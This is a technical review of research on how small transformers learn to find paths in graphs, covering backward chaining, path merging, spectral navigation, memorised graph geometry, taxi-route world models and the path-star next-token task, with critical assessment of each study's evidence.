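$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\},$$

where the bars denote the number of edges. In the example tree, the goal is nine edges from the root, and the other branch ends after six. A search that looks six steps ahead finds that this branch doesn't lead to the goal, so the lookahead is 6. A distant goal can also be an easy one. If every other branch stops after one step, the lookahead is 1 however long the path is.

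Random graphs rarely require much lookahead. Saparov and colleagues used three training distributions. For the first, which they call naive, they put the nodes in a hidden order and gave each new node between one and four randomly chosen parents among the earlier ones. The lookahead was usually 1 or 2 and was extremely unlikely to exceed 6. In the second distribution, the star, several chains of equal length lead out from the start, and the goal is at the end of one.

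The third, balanced distribution is meant to make statistical shortcuts useless. To build a graph with lookahead $L$, Saparov and colleagues begin with a chain of $L$ edges from start to goal and attach further chains of at least that length to the start. The start would then be easy to recognise as the only node with no incoming edge, so they often add a chain leading into it. They then add nodes with random edges, which gives a few nodes many neighbours, and shuffle the node numbers. All values of $L$ are equally common.

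They trained a six-layer network with one head per layer on 883 million examples from each distribution. Unlike the model for trees, it let every token attend to every other token, including later ones. The graphs had up to 41 nodes, enough for a start node and two chains of 20, so the largest possible lookahead was 20.

The network trained on naive graphs had low accuracy even at a lookahead of 5, although its training data included such cases. The network trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive ones. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds. Saparov and colleagues saw similar training behaviour when they wrote the edges as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and asked for the next step of a proof.

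These results show that a small transformer can learn to find paths on graphs with few easy cues, but the solution it learns has a limited range. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 also solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none with longer lookaheads.

### Merging reachable sets

Saparov and colleagues conclude that these transformers use path merging. Each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. In each layer, the position attends to a node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. All positions do this at once, so the distance a set covers can double with each layer.

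In a chain of eight nodes, 1 → 2 → … → 8, the first layer joins the two ends of each edge. The set at node 1 then grows as follows.

| After layer | Set at node 1 | Set just added | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 2, 3 (from node 2) | 2 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 (from node 3) | 4 |
| 4 | 1 to 8 | 5 to 8 (from node 5) | 7 |

The third layer can cover two more steps at once because node 3 already has its own set of reachable nodes. The fourth layer would cover eight steps if the chain were long enough. At a fork, the right next node is the neighbour whose set contains the goal.

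The method also works in the other direction, with each node storing the nodes that lead to it. Saparov and colleagues found this pattern in one of their trained networks, which was trained on lookaheads up to 20. On 100 graphs with lookahead 9, each node mostly copied from one step back along the path in layers 1 and 2, two steps back in layer 3 and four in layer 4. The stretch of path stored at each node therefore doubles with each layer, from one step after layer 1 to eight after layer 4.

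The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 was less regular. Its first and fourth layers seemed to work backwards from the goal, and its second and third forwards from the start. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on the random starting weights, but the two networks had different training data, which could also explain the difference.

Many of the merges were also not maximal, meaning that they didn't join the largest sets available at that layer. Maximal merging covers 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 steps, so a network that merged this way and could cover 12 steps would also cover 16. The actual network failed at 15. A less efficient shortcut was enough during training, because the lookahead never exceeded 12 and the network had more layers than it needed.

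### Reconstructing the computation

Brinkmann and colleagues tested a specific explanation of their model. Saparov and colleagues instead developed a method that first maps how information flows through the network on a given input, then compares the result with an algorithm.

For each input, the researchers start at the last layer and set one attention weight at a time to zero or to a large value. If the change clearly lowers the score of the network's prediction, they mark that weight as important. They then repeat this for the earlier layers, where they also mark weights that affect the important ones in the last layer.

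Next, they investigate why the network attends where it does. They replace one node's number throughout the input, or remove the information about one position, and check whether an important attention score changes. This shows which features of the input the two connected positions must contain. Finally, they work forwards from the first layer and keep only the connections whose required features could have arrived through connections they have already explained. They also discard any connection that does not lead to the output.

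An input counts as explained by path merging if every node on the path has an unbroken chain of merges from its token in the first layer to the last token in the final layer. The test covered 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead. Path merging explained almost all inputs in the trained networks, and the test did not find it in an untrained network.

The untrained network shows that the method doesn't detect path merging everywhere. It is a fairly weak control, though, because an untrained network can't solve the task. A network that solves the task in some other way would be a stricter control. The method also discards attention operations that are neither merges nor copies from nodes reachable from the start or goal, so it can show that a complete chain of merges is present, but not that the network uses nothing else. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms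 or heuristics on some inputs.

The method requires so much computation that it is practical only for small models. The number of passes grows with the number of attention weights multiplied by the number of features to test, and a six-layer network with 128 input tokens has 98,304 attention weights per input.

### Two mechanisms compared

Both kinds of network start by joining the two ends of each edge, and from there they differ.

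| | Backward chaining | Path merging |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | the goal | every node at once |
| Distance gained per layer | one edge | up to the distance already covered |
| Distance after six layers | 5 | up to 32 |
| Information stored | one path | a set of nodes at each node |

The difference is smaller than it looks in the table. The registers in the tree model also work from several nodes in parallel, and the last two layers join the results, a step Brinkmann and colleagues call path merging. But their model merges only at the end and from a few starting points, while the networks of Saparov and colleagues can merge in every layer.

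The two groups may have found different mechanisms because their tasks and networks differed. In a tree, a network tracing the path back from the goal has to track only one node at a time, while in a graph where nodes have several parents it would have to follow all of them. In the tree model, each position can also attend only to earlier ones, so no position in the edge list can use edges that come later. The other networks had no such restriction, and every node could collect information from the entire graph. Nobody has yet trained the same network on both tasks to see which of these differences matters.

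The number of layers a network needs depends on the mechanism it uses. Reaching 20 steps takes 21 layers by backward chaining from the goal alone, compared with six by maximal path merging. The networks of Ye and colleagues did even better, tripling their reach with each layer, but on graphs whose edges run both ways.

### Does a larger network search further?

Saparov and colleagues found that transformers become harder to train as graphs grow, even though a slightly deeper network should handle much larger graphs if the reach can double with every layer. They trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starting points for each size and 236 million examples per run. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that reached 99.5% training accuracy fell almost to zero.

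Too little depth can't be the reason, because eight layers of maximal merging cover 128 steps and a graph with 41 nodes has a lookahead of at most 20. Ye and colleagues' explanation, that a network falls back on a heuristic when its training graphs exceed its capacity, is therefore also unlikely to apply here. But larger graphs allow longer lookaheads, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more nodes from the effect of longer searches.

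Saparov and colleagues then kept the graphs at 31 nodes and varied the size of the network. Larger networks partly learned the task sooner and then plateaued, but size had no visible effect on how much more training they needed to get past the plateau. The result was the same with rotary position encoding and attention limited to earlier tokens, as in most current language models. Larger networks did not overcome the difficulty even when they could write out intermediate steps. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to give transformers robust search abilities.

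That is a strong conclusion to draw from very small models. The networks in the graph-size experiment had one head per layer and a hidden dimension of 16, and every network started with random weights, while a language model has already learned a great deal from text. Training also mixed all lookaheads from the beginning. Saparov and colleagues mention some of these limits and write that much larger models might still acquire the ability. They add that it might help to use a different architecture or a curriculum that starts with easy problems and gradually makes them harder.

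Members of the same group have since tried the curriculum. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained language models to give the next step of a proof without writing anything else first. Each stage of training included problems up to a maximum lookahead, which rose once the model got 98% of recent examples right. The number of made-up words in the problems rose with it.

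Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads up to 256 when trained on a curriculum that raised the maximum lookahead by eight at each stage. With the same compute but all difficulties mixed from the start, it stayed at about 45%. For lookaheads up to 128, the model also learned without the curriculum, but needed between 1.25 and 2.27 times as much compute.

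Size also made a difference. Huang and colleagues compared four Pythia models, which all had the same pretraining data, and fitted a curve to the progress of the three larger ones:

$$L = L_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-(C/C_0)^k}\right).$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $C_0$ and $k$ determine the shape of the curve, and $L_{\max}$ is the lookahead that the curve approaches but never passes.

| Model | Lookahead after about $10^{21}$ operations | Longest lookahead reached | Fitted ceiling $L_{\max}$ |
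|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9 | 9 | not fitted |
| Pythia-410M | 44 | 46 | 51 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 58 | 75 | 82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 94 | 133 | 235 |

The largest model's fitted ceiling is the least certain, because its training ended at 57% of that value and a curve with no ceiling predicted the length of its later training stages equally well. Parameter count alone does not determine the ceiling, since Qwen3-0.6B has a fitted ceiling of 324, higher than that of any Pythia model.

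These results count against the claim that scale does not help, but Huang and colleagues changed the training order, the starting weights and the graphs all at once. Pretraining had a particularly large effect. With $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, Pythia-1.4B reached a lookahead of 63 from its pretrained weights but only 23 from random ones, and Qwen3-0.6B reached 244 and 35 respectively. So without pretraining, a network with 1.4 billion parameters got little further than the 20 steps that Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network had learned, although the two were trained on different versions of the task. Huang and colleagues did not compare a range of model sizes without pretraining or without a curriculum, so the original claim may still hold under its original conditions.

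Their problems also have a simpler shape, since the hardest ones at each stage consist of just two chains, one correct and one wrong. When Huang and colleagues allowed more branches, Qwen3-0.6B reached a lookahead of only 72 with three and 64 with four, using the same amount of compute that had taken it to 128 with two. All their experiments used a single random seed, whereas Saparov and colleagues had found large differences between seeds.

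Huang and colleagues did not look inside their models, so the mechanism is unknown. Qwen3-0.6B has far fewer than 256 layers, so it can't be tracing back from the goal one edge per layer. Maximal path merging doesn't fit well either. A network that merged this way and had mastered 65 steps should need little further training to cover 128, but Pythia-1.4B used about 42% of its compute to get from a lookahead of 70 to 75. It may use smaller merges, like the network that stopped at 14, or it may merge correctly but have increasing trouble distinguishing hundreds of nodes.

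## How can a model produce valid or shortest routes without exploring the graph?

Backward chaining and path merging both follow edges, so the number of layers limits how far they reach. A model can also choose its next node by a score that reflects how close each candidate is to the goal. If every prompt contains a new graph, the model has to compute these scores from the edges in the prompt. If all prompts concern one fixed graph, training can store the information needed for the scores in the weights, and the prompt only has to include the start and the goal.

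### Distances between edges

*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in connected, undirected graphs with 3 to 10 nodes. Each prompt lists the graph's edges and nodes, followed by the start and the goal. There are about 12 million such graphs, ignoring node labels, and the models were tested only on graphs absent from training. The researchers shuffled the labels and the order of the edges so that the models couldn't rely on either. One-layer models failed to learn the task, but two-layer models learned it even with a single attention head.

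A two-layer model that chained backward from the goal would cover only one edge. Cohen and colleagues found no sign of a step-by-step method. They propose that the models place the graph's edges in a space where distance roughly tracks the number of steps between them. They used this idea to build Spectral Line Navigation, an algorithm that runs without a neural network.

The algorithm begins with the line graph, which has one node for each edge of the original graph. Two nodes of the line graph are neighbours if the original edges share an endpoint. The next step is to compute the normalised Laplacian of the line graph, a matrix with the entries

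$$\bar{L}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = j, \\ -1/\sqrt{d_i d_j} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are neighbours}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of $i$. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue here is zero, and its eigenvector reflects only how many neighbours each node has. The eigenvectors with the next smallest eigenvalues change slowly across the graph, so nodes that are close together tend to get similar numbers. The algorithm uses these numbers as coordinates for the original edges.

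At each step, it compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the goal and finds the pair whose coordinates are closest. It then moves along that pair's edge from the current node and repeats until it reaches the goal.

Take a ring of five nodes, 1–2–3–4–5–1, with a sixth node attached to node 3. The two most useful eigenvectors, both multiplied by the same constant, give these coordinates:

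| Edge | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–1 | 3–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1.41 | −1.38 | −1.38 | 1.41 | 2.64 | −2.10 |
| Second coordinate | 2.57 | 1.73 | −1.73 | −2.57 | 0 | 0 |

The first coordinate is enough to get from node 1 to node 6. Node 6 has only one edge, 3–6. At node 1, edge 1–2 is 3.51 away from edge 3–6 and edge 5–1 is 4.74 away, so the algorithm moves to node 2. There, edge 2–3 is 0.72 away, so it moves to node 3. Edge 3–6 itself starts at node 3, at distance zero, so the algorithm follows it and reaches node 6 by the shortest path.

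With the first coordinate alone, the algorithm doesn't find the shortest route from node 1 to node 4. Edges 1–2 and 4–5 are mirror images and have the same first coordinate, so the algorithm moves to node 2, although the route through node 5 is one edge shorter. The second coordinate separates the two edges. With both coordinates, the distance between 1–2 and 4–5 is 5.14, and the distance between 5–1 and 4–5 is 2.85. The second distance is the smallest of the four, so the algorithm correctly chooses node 5.

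### How good is the evidence for the spectral method?

On the test set, the model reached 99.42% accuracy and Spectral Line Navigation 99.32%. These similar scores are only limited evidence that the model uses this algorithm. One eigenvector was enough for roughly 80% of the graphs, and Cohen and colleagues used more for the rest. They describe using as many as the algorithm needed to find the shortest path. If they chose the number separately for each graph, they had to know the right answer to do so, and the algorithm would presumably score lower with a fixed number. Any other accurate algorithm would also score close to the model. Comparing which problems the model and the algorithm fail on would be more informative, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

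The activations provide more specific evidence. A marker token follows each edge in the prompt, and after the first layer, the distances between the activations at these markers resemble the distances between the eigenvector coordinates. The similarity is 0.91 to 0.93 for models with one, two or four heads and 0.83 for models with eight, where 1 is a perfect match. In the second layer, one head attends mainly to edges at the current node and another to edges at the goal, the two groups that the algorithm compares.

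This evidence is correlational, because Cohen and colleagues did not alter the activations to test whether the model's route would change. They had to average the distances over 100 shuffled versions of each graph, because a marker can't contain information about edges that come later in the list. The high similarity therefore describes an average, not the information available to the model on any one prompt. The reported values are also the best from a grid of settings.

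A more basic problem is that eigenvector distances correlate with ordinary distances, so a model that stored the number of steps between edges would probably show a high similarity too. Such a model may be possible, since the method of Ye and colleagues covers nine steps in two layers, and two nodes in a connected ten-node graph are at most nine steps apart. However, their networks let every node use the whole graph, which the models here can't do.

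Cohen and colleagues made one prediction in advance. A graph with ten nodes can have 45 edges, so the Laplacian of its line graph can have 45 rows, and they argued that the model's activations need more than 45 dimensions to represent it. As predicted, models with 64 dimensions learned the task and models with 32 did not. The smaller models succeeded when the graphs had at most 25 edges and failed again at 35. But the prediction doesn't follow very clearly from the algorithm, which often needs only one coordinate per edge. Other methods that track every edge would also need more dimensions for more edges.

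The models' mistakes fit the theory fairly well. Most occurred when many paths were only slightly longer than the shortest one, so a small error in an estimated distance could change the choice. Breadth-first search would still find the shortest path in these graphs. But any slightly uncertain model would also have more ways to go wrong on them.

### Two tables for one fixed graph

A model that always works on the same graph does not need to compute distances from the prompt. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on paths from a single directed graph. Each training example contains a start, a goal and a path between them, and at test time the model must produce paths between new pairs.

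Two tables are enough to solve this task. The adjacency table records which edges exist, and the reachability table records which nodes can reach which goals. At each step, the model outputs any neighbour of the current node that can reach the goal. It doesn't have to explore the graph at this point because the reachability table already contains the result of the exploration. Wang and colleagues prove that a one-layer, one-head transformer can store both tables if its width grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

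They then analyse how a simplified version of this transformer learns. Its attention looks only at the goal $t$. If $i$ is the current node, the probability that the model chooses node $k$ next is proportional to

$$\exp\left(M_{i,k} + V_{t,k}\right).$$

The matrix $M$ in the feedforward part comes to represent the adjacency table, and the matrix $V$ in the attention layer comes to represent part of the reachability relation. Wang and colleagues prove that training keeps lowering $V_{t,k}$ unless some training path to $t$ contains $k$ somewhere after the path's first node. The model therefore can't distinguish a node that can reach the goal but never appeared in this way from one that can't reach it.

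A graph with four nodes and the edges A→B, A→C and B→D illustrates the problem. The model is trained on each edge as a separate path and must then find a path from A to D.

| Next node | Is there an edge from A? | Was it on a training path to D, after the start? |
|---|---|---|
| B (correct) | yes | no |
| C (dead end) | yes | no |
| D | no | yes |

B appears on a training path to D only as the starting node, which the model never had to predict. If all weights start at zero, the model learns the same things about B and C as steps from A and as steps toward D. It therefore gives them exactly equal probabilities throughout training and chooses B at most half the time.

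A person would combine "A leads to B" with "B leads to D" to infer that A leads to D. The training loss discourages the model from learning this transitive inference. To favour B on the way to D, the model would have to raise $V_{D,B}$, but on the training path from B to D, a higher $V_{D,B}$ makes it more likely to predict B again instead of D. A single training path that passed through B on its way to D would solve the problem.

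Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with one to six layers on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. In the one-layer models that did well, nearly all the attention went to the goal, as the theory assumes. The part of the output that depends on the current node closely matched the adjacency table. The part that depends on the goal gave high weights to observed reachable pairs, but gave unobserved reachable pairs about the same low weights as unreachable ones.

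Accuracy was usually much lower when the model had to join several pieces of training paths, even with six layers and six heads. Adding layers improved overall accuracy slightly at best. The theorem covers only the simplified one-layer model, so it can't by itself explain why a deeper network, which has the capacity to chain two facts together, doesn't learn to.

### Distances stored in the embeddings

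Under other training conditions, transformers do find paths that they have never seen in full. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) used path-star graphs, in which chains of equal length lead out from the start node, as in the star graphs of Saparov and colleagues. Transformers trained to predict the next token fail on even small path-star graphs when the graph is given in the prompt. This study instead kept the graph fixed and named only the goal in the prompt.

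Training mixed two kinds of examples. In the first, the model received a node and had to name a neighbour, and together these examples covered every edge in both directions. In the second, it received the end of a chain and had to produce the whole path from the start node, but these examples covered only 75% of the chains. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes in 10,000 chains, twelve-layer transformers found the paths in the remaining chains with up to 100% accuracy. They could do this even when the path examples trained them only on the first step, which a random guess gets right once in 10,000 tries.

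This is surprising if one thinks of the weights as a list of separate facts. To find the first step, the model would have to look up the node before the goal, then the node before that, and so on along the chain. Twelve layers may well be enough for these lookups, but the lookups should be very hard to learn because the training signal depends only on the end result and the number of ways to combine them grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

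Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the models store the graph differently. They compare two ways to score how strongly node $u$ suggests node $v$, where $\Phi(u)$ is the vector (the embedding) that the model has learned for $u$:

$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v).$$

In associative memory, the embeddings can be arbitrary, and the matrix $W$ stores which pairs are neighbours. In geometric memory, the positions of the embeddings encode the information, and nodes that are several edges apart can still have related positions. If all nodes of a chain lie close together, the model only has to choose the neighbour of the start node that is closest to the goal to find the first step, however long the chain is.

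The learned embeddings do have this structure. The two ends of a chain are closer to each other than to the ends of other chains, even in chains whose paths the model never saw during training. The structure also appears, less clearly, in transformers trained only on edges. Models whose embeddings were frozen during training failed at the task of composing lookups. This is stronger evidence than the distances alone because it shows that changing the embeddings matters for learning, but it doesn't show that a trained model compares distances in exactly the way described.

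On small graphs, the node positions resemble eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian. Spectral Line Navigation uses the same kind of coordinates, but for edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues use powers of the adjacency matrix $A$ to explain why such coordinates contain information about distant nodes. The matrix $A^\ell$ counts walks of $\ell$ steps, and as $\ell$ grows, a few leading eigenvectors of $A$ account for more and more of it. A model that keeps mainly these eigenvectors while memorising edges therefore also captures which nodes are connected over longer distances.

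According to the paper, it is unclear why training produces the geometric arrangement. These networks have room for associative memory, which for sparse graphs such as path-stars takes up at most about twice as much space as geometric memory. Associative memory is also easier to find. On a tiny path-star graph, a network with frozen embeddings memorised all the edges in two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about a hundred steps to form.

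These results seem to contradict *ALPINE*. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in the training data, since Wang and colleagues trained their models on paths and not on separate edges. The direction of the edges may also matter. Without reversed edges, the models had trouble with the large path-star graphs. In the example with four nodes, learning the edge between B and D in both directions could bring B and D closer together and so lead the model to prefer B over C. No experiment has yet added reversed edges to the *ALPINE* graphs.

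Path-star graphs also suit this kind of memory unusually well, because their chains don't overlap and each can form its own cluster. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tried a harder graph in which every node along a path branches in two. Transformers did better than chance on it, but had much more trouble when all the test paths lay in branches that contained no training paths.

### Taxi routes without a consistent map

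Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides. Their street graph has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, with loops, one-way streets and many routes between the same two places. Each training sequence contains an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions.

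The sequence contains directions, not intersections, so the model has to track the current intersection, as with the position of the walker on a line. The current intersection and the destination make up the state of an automaton, and the street map determines how each turn changes that state.

Vafa and colleagues trained one model on each of three kinds of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. All three models gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of new origin–destination pairs. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. A linear probe identified the current intersection from the activations with at least 91% accuracy.

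Such results can hide serious errors, as an extreme example in the paper shows. Two players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full, and the only rule is that nobody may use a full column. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It can make an illegal move only once a column is full, which happens near the end of the game. In general, the Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two different states of an automaton in its smallest form, some sequence is valid from one but not from the other. That sequence may be long, so checking one move at a time can miss the difference.

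Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations in two ways, counting a continuation as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different states and compares the shortest continuations that tell them apart. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

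| Training routes | Next turn valid | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low recall in the top two rows partly reflects what those models learned to do. A perfect planner of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, so it would miss many legal continuations even if it had an accurate map. The low compression scores are harder to explain this way, because the shortest way from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how one got to the intersection. A perfect planner would therefore make the same predictions after both routes. However, the test is strict, because it counts a difference even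 when a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other.

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk model. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map contains streets that run in impossible directions and would need flyovers over other streets. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors introduced at the same rate as the model's. This map was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes are not just random errors in following a correct map.

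Detours show when this matters in practice. At each turn, with a fixed probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached, then let the model continue. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
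| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

A second version replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. When 1% of turns were replaced this way, the shortest-path model completed 66% of its routes. The shortest paths in its training data average nearly 40 turns, so about a third of routes of that length would contain a detour at this rate. A similar share failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

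One explanation is that shortest paths never contain pointless turns, so the model trained on them had no practice in recovering from one. The random-walk model had seen such turns all the time, and it coped well with detours even though its map was impossible and it failed the compression test for half of the states. A model therefore doesn't need a consistent map to handle detours, and it can be useful without passing these tests.

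Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and one on randomly generated games. Both did well on the next-move test and the probe, but only the model trained on generated games did well on compression and distinction. It was also the only one that kept making legal moves after the researchers forced it to make unusual ones.

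### When the prompt and the memory disagree

A model can also read some edges from the prompt and remember others. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on prompts that each show at most ten nodes of a larger graph, with the task of finding a path within the part shown. Because the larger graph never changed, the models could also memorize its edges.

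The researchers scored a path as locally correct if it used only edges in the prompt, and as "existing" if all its edges were in the full graph. They also tested the model by giving it a start and a goal without any edges. In one experiment, the full graph had ten nodes, and each prompt left out 40% or 60% of its edges. The models soon reached 100% on the test without edges, while local accuracy rose more slowly, so they had learned the full graph before they learned to use only the edges in the prompt.

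With a full graph of 50 nodes, memorising took longer and local accuracy rose faster, but the model still produced more paths that existed in the full graph than paths that were locally correct. Each prompt in this experiment included every edge between the nodes it showed, so the additional paths must have passed through nodes that weren't in the prompt. Checking only whether each edge existed in the full graph would have missed this error.

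Dai and colleagues studied the mechanism with circuit tracing, which replaces parts of a network with imitations that are easier to interpret and then follows how they contribute to a prediction. In one example, the model has to go from node 4 to node 7 through node 5. The trace shows it combining the edges 4–5 and 5–7 before it predicts node 5, which looks like a small case of path merging. Another model could recall a node's neighbours in a graph of 3,000 nodes from the node's name alone. In models with wider layers, more of this information was already in the embeddings.

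These traces are less conclusive than the accuracy tests. They describe the imitations, which may not work exactly like the original network, and Dai and colleagues write that the limits of circuit tracing need more study. The traces also don't show whether merged edges or remembered neighbours decided a given answer. One could test this by removing an edge from the prompt and checking whether the model still uses it.

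## Why do path-star graphs defeat next-token training, and how far can hidden look-ahead reach?

Transformers can memorise a large, fixed path-star graph, but standard training usually fails when every prompt contains a new graph, even one with nine nodes. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed this version of the task as a minimal test of planning and blamed the failure on training models to predict one token at a time. Later papers dispute that explanation because fairly small changes to the training data make the task learnable.

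### One difficult choice

The prompt lists the edges of a path-star graph in random order and names the start and the goal, which is the last node of one of the chains, or arms. The model has to write the path between them. An example from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, has three arms:

- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3

The start is node 4 and the goal is node 7, so the correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The prompt lists the nine edges in jumbled order, beginning 9→1, 10→6, 8→2. Node 4 has three neighbours, and the only way to tell which one leads to the goal is to follow their arms to the end. All arms are equally long, so the lookahead is the length of one arm, here three edges. After the first choice, there is only one way forward at each step.

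Working backward from the goal involves no choices. The only edge into node 7 comes from node 2, and the only edge into node 2 comes from node 8, a neighbour of the start. A model that chained backward, as the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues does, would need just two lookups to find the right first node.

### Why training misses the easy solution

During training, the model does not continue from its own output. At each position it receives the correct path up to that point and has to predict the next node, a method known as teacher forcing. For a prompt $p$ and a path $r_1, \ldots, r_n$, training maximises

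$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}).$$

In the example, this gives the model three predictions to learn after the start node.

| Node to predict | Path given to the model | Edges that leave the latest node |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4→8, 4→5, 4→9 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | 8→2 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 2 | 2→7 |

To predict nodes 2 and 7, the model only has to find the one edge that leaves the latest node and copy its other end, so it can ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but stopped tapping its hoof when it noticed involuntary cues from its trainer. More data would not contradict the rule, because it is correct on every path-star graph as long as the model is given the first node.

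The cheat matters because predicting the later nodes could have helped the model learn to work backward from the goal. Node 2 is one lookup back from the goal and node 8 is two, so a model that learned to find node 2 from the goal would already have half of the backward method. Once the model can copy node 2 from the edge list, it makes no more errors there, so only the first node still provides a training signal.

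That signal is very weak. If each lookup could use any of ten operations, an arm with four edges would allow 10,000 combinations, and an arm with 20 edges would allow $10^{20}$. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a single wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node, so a nearly correct combination does no better than chance, and training gets no signal about which lookups are already right. They prove that learning then takes exponential time, but under assumptions that they say may not hold here. A model that used the same operation for every lookup would have only ten options, and path merging would need fewer successive steps.

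Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT-style transformer from scratch, fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 large, and trained Mamba, a recurrent architecture. Each model was trained on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node numbers between 0 and 99, and tested on new graphs of the same shape. The models fitted their training data perfectly, but on new graphs with $d$ arms they found the right path about $1/d$ of the time (50% with two arms, 20% with five), no better than choosing an arm at random.

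Two further tests show where the error occurs. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, wherever the goal was (except on graphs with many arms, which were hard to train on). The models' accuracy on the first node alone was again about $1/d$. This differs from the gradual build-up of small errors in long outputs. A model that gets 1% of tokens wrong will spoil 87% of its 200-token answers, but a program that checks and corrects its steps might still rescue many of them. Here the model has not learned which arm to choose in the first place.

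Training on reversed paths removed the problem. If the model writes 7, 2, 8, 4, each node follows from the previous one by a single lookup, and even the models trained from scratch learned this. In another experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the original order but replaced the path in the input with uninformative tokens, so the models had to work out every node from the graph alone. Most models couldn't even fit their training data this way, but models did learn the task on some of the easier graphs, starting with the nodes near the goal.

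### Which changes make it learnable?

Frydenlund removed the cheat more directly, by training models to predict only the first node. They still failed in all 11 runs at each of four graph sizes. Bachmann and Nagarajan report the same result, which is consistent with their view that the cheat does harm by using up the rest of the path as a training signal. The failures mean that blocking the cheat is not enough, and that something makes the first node hard to learn from the goal alone.

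Transformers can express a solution to the path-star task, so a lack of expressive power doesn't explain why next-token training fails. Frydenlund wrote solutions in RASP, a small programming language whose programs can run as transformers. One works for ordinary language models, but it is more complicated because their positions can't attend to later ones. To join two edges of an arm, the model needs one rule if the edge nearer the start comes first in the prompt and another if it comes second.

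Part of the difficulty was overfitting. With 100 possible node numbers and two arms of four edges, there are about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ combinations of graph and goal. The two million training examples in these experiments would almost never include the same graph with two different goals, so a model could link the answer to any node in the graph. Frydenlund therefore added a second copy of each graph with a different goal. A transformer in which every position could attend to every other, trained to fill in hidden nodes of the path, then succeeded in at least 91% of runs at every size. Next-token models with unrestricted attention within the prompt succeeded in a minority of runs, and ordinary language-model transformers succeeded in none.

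Ordinary transformers learned the task in every run when the prompt gave the start and goal first and then listed each arm's edges together and in order, but they could have done so without following any edges. The first node of each arm was always the same number of tokens before the arm's end, so a model could find the goal in the edge list and count back a fixed distance.

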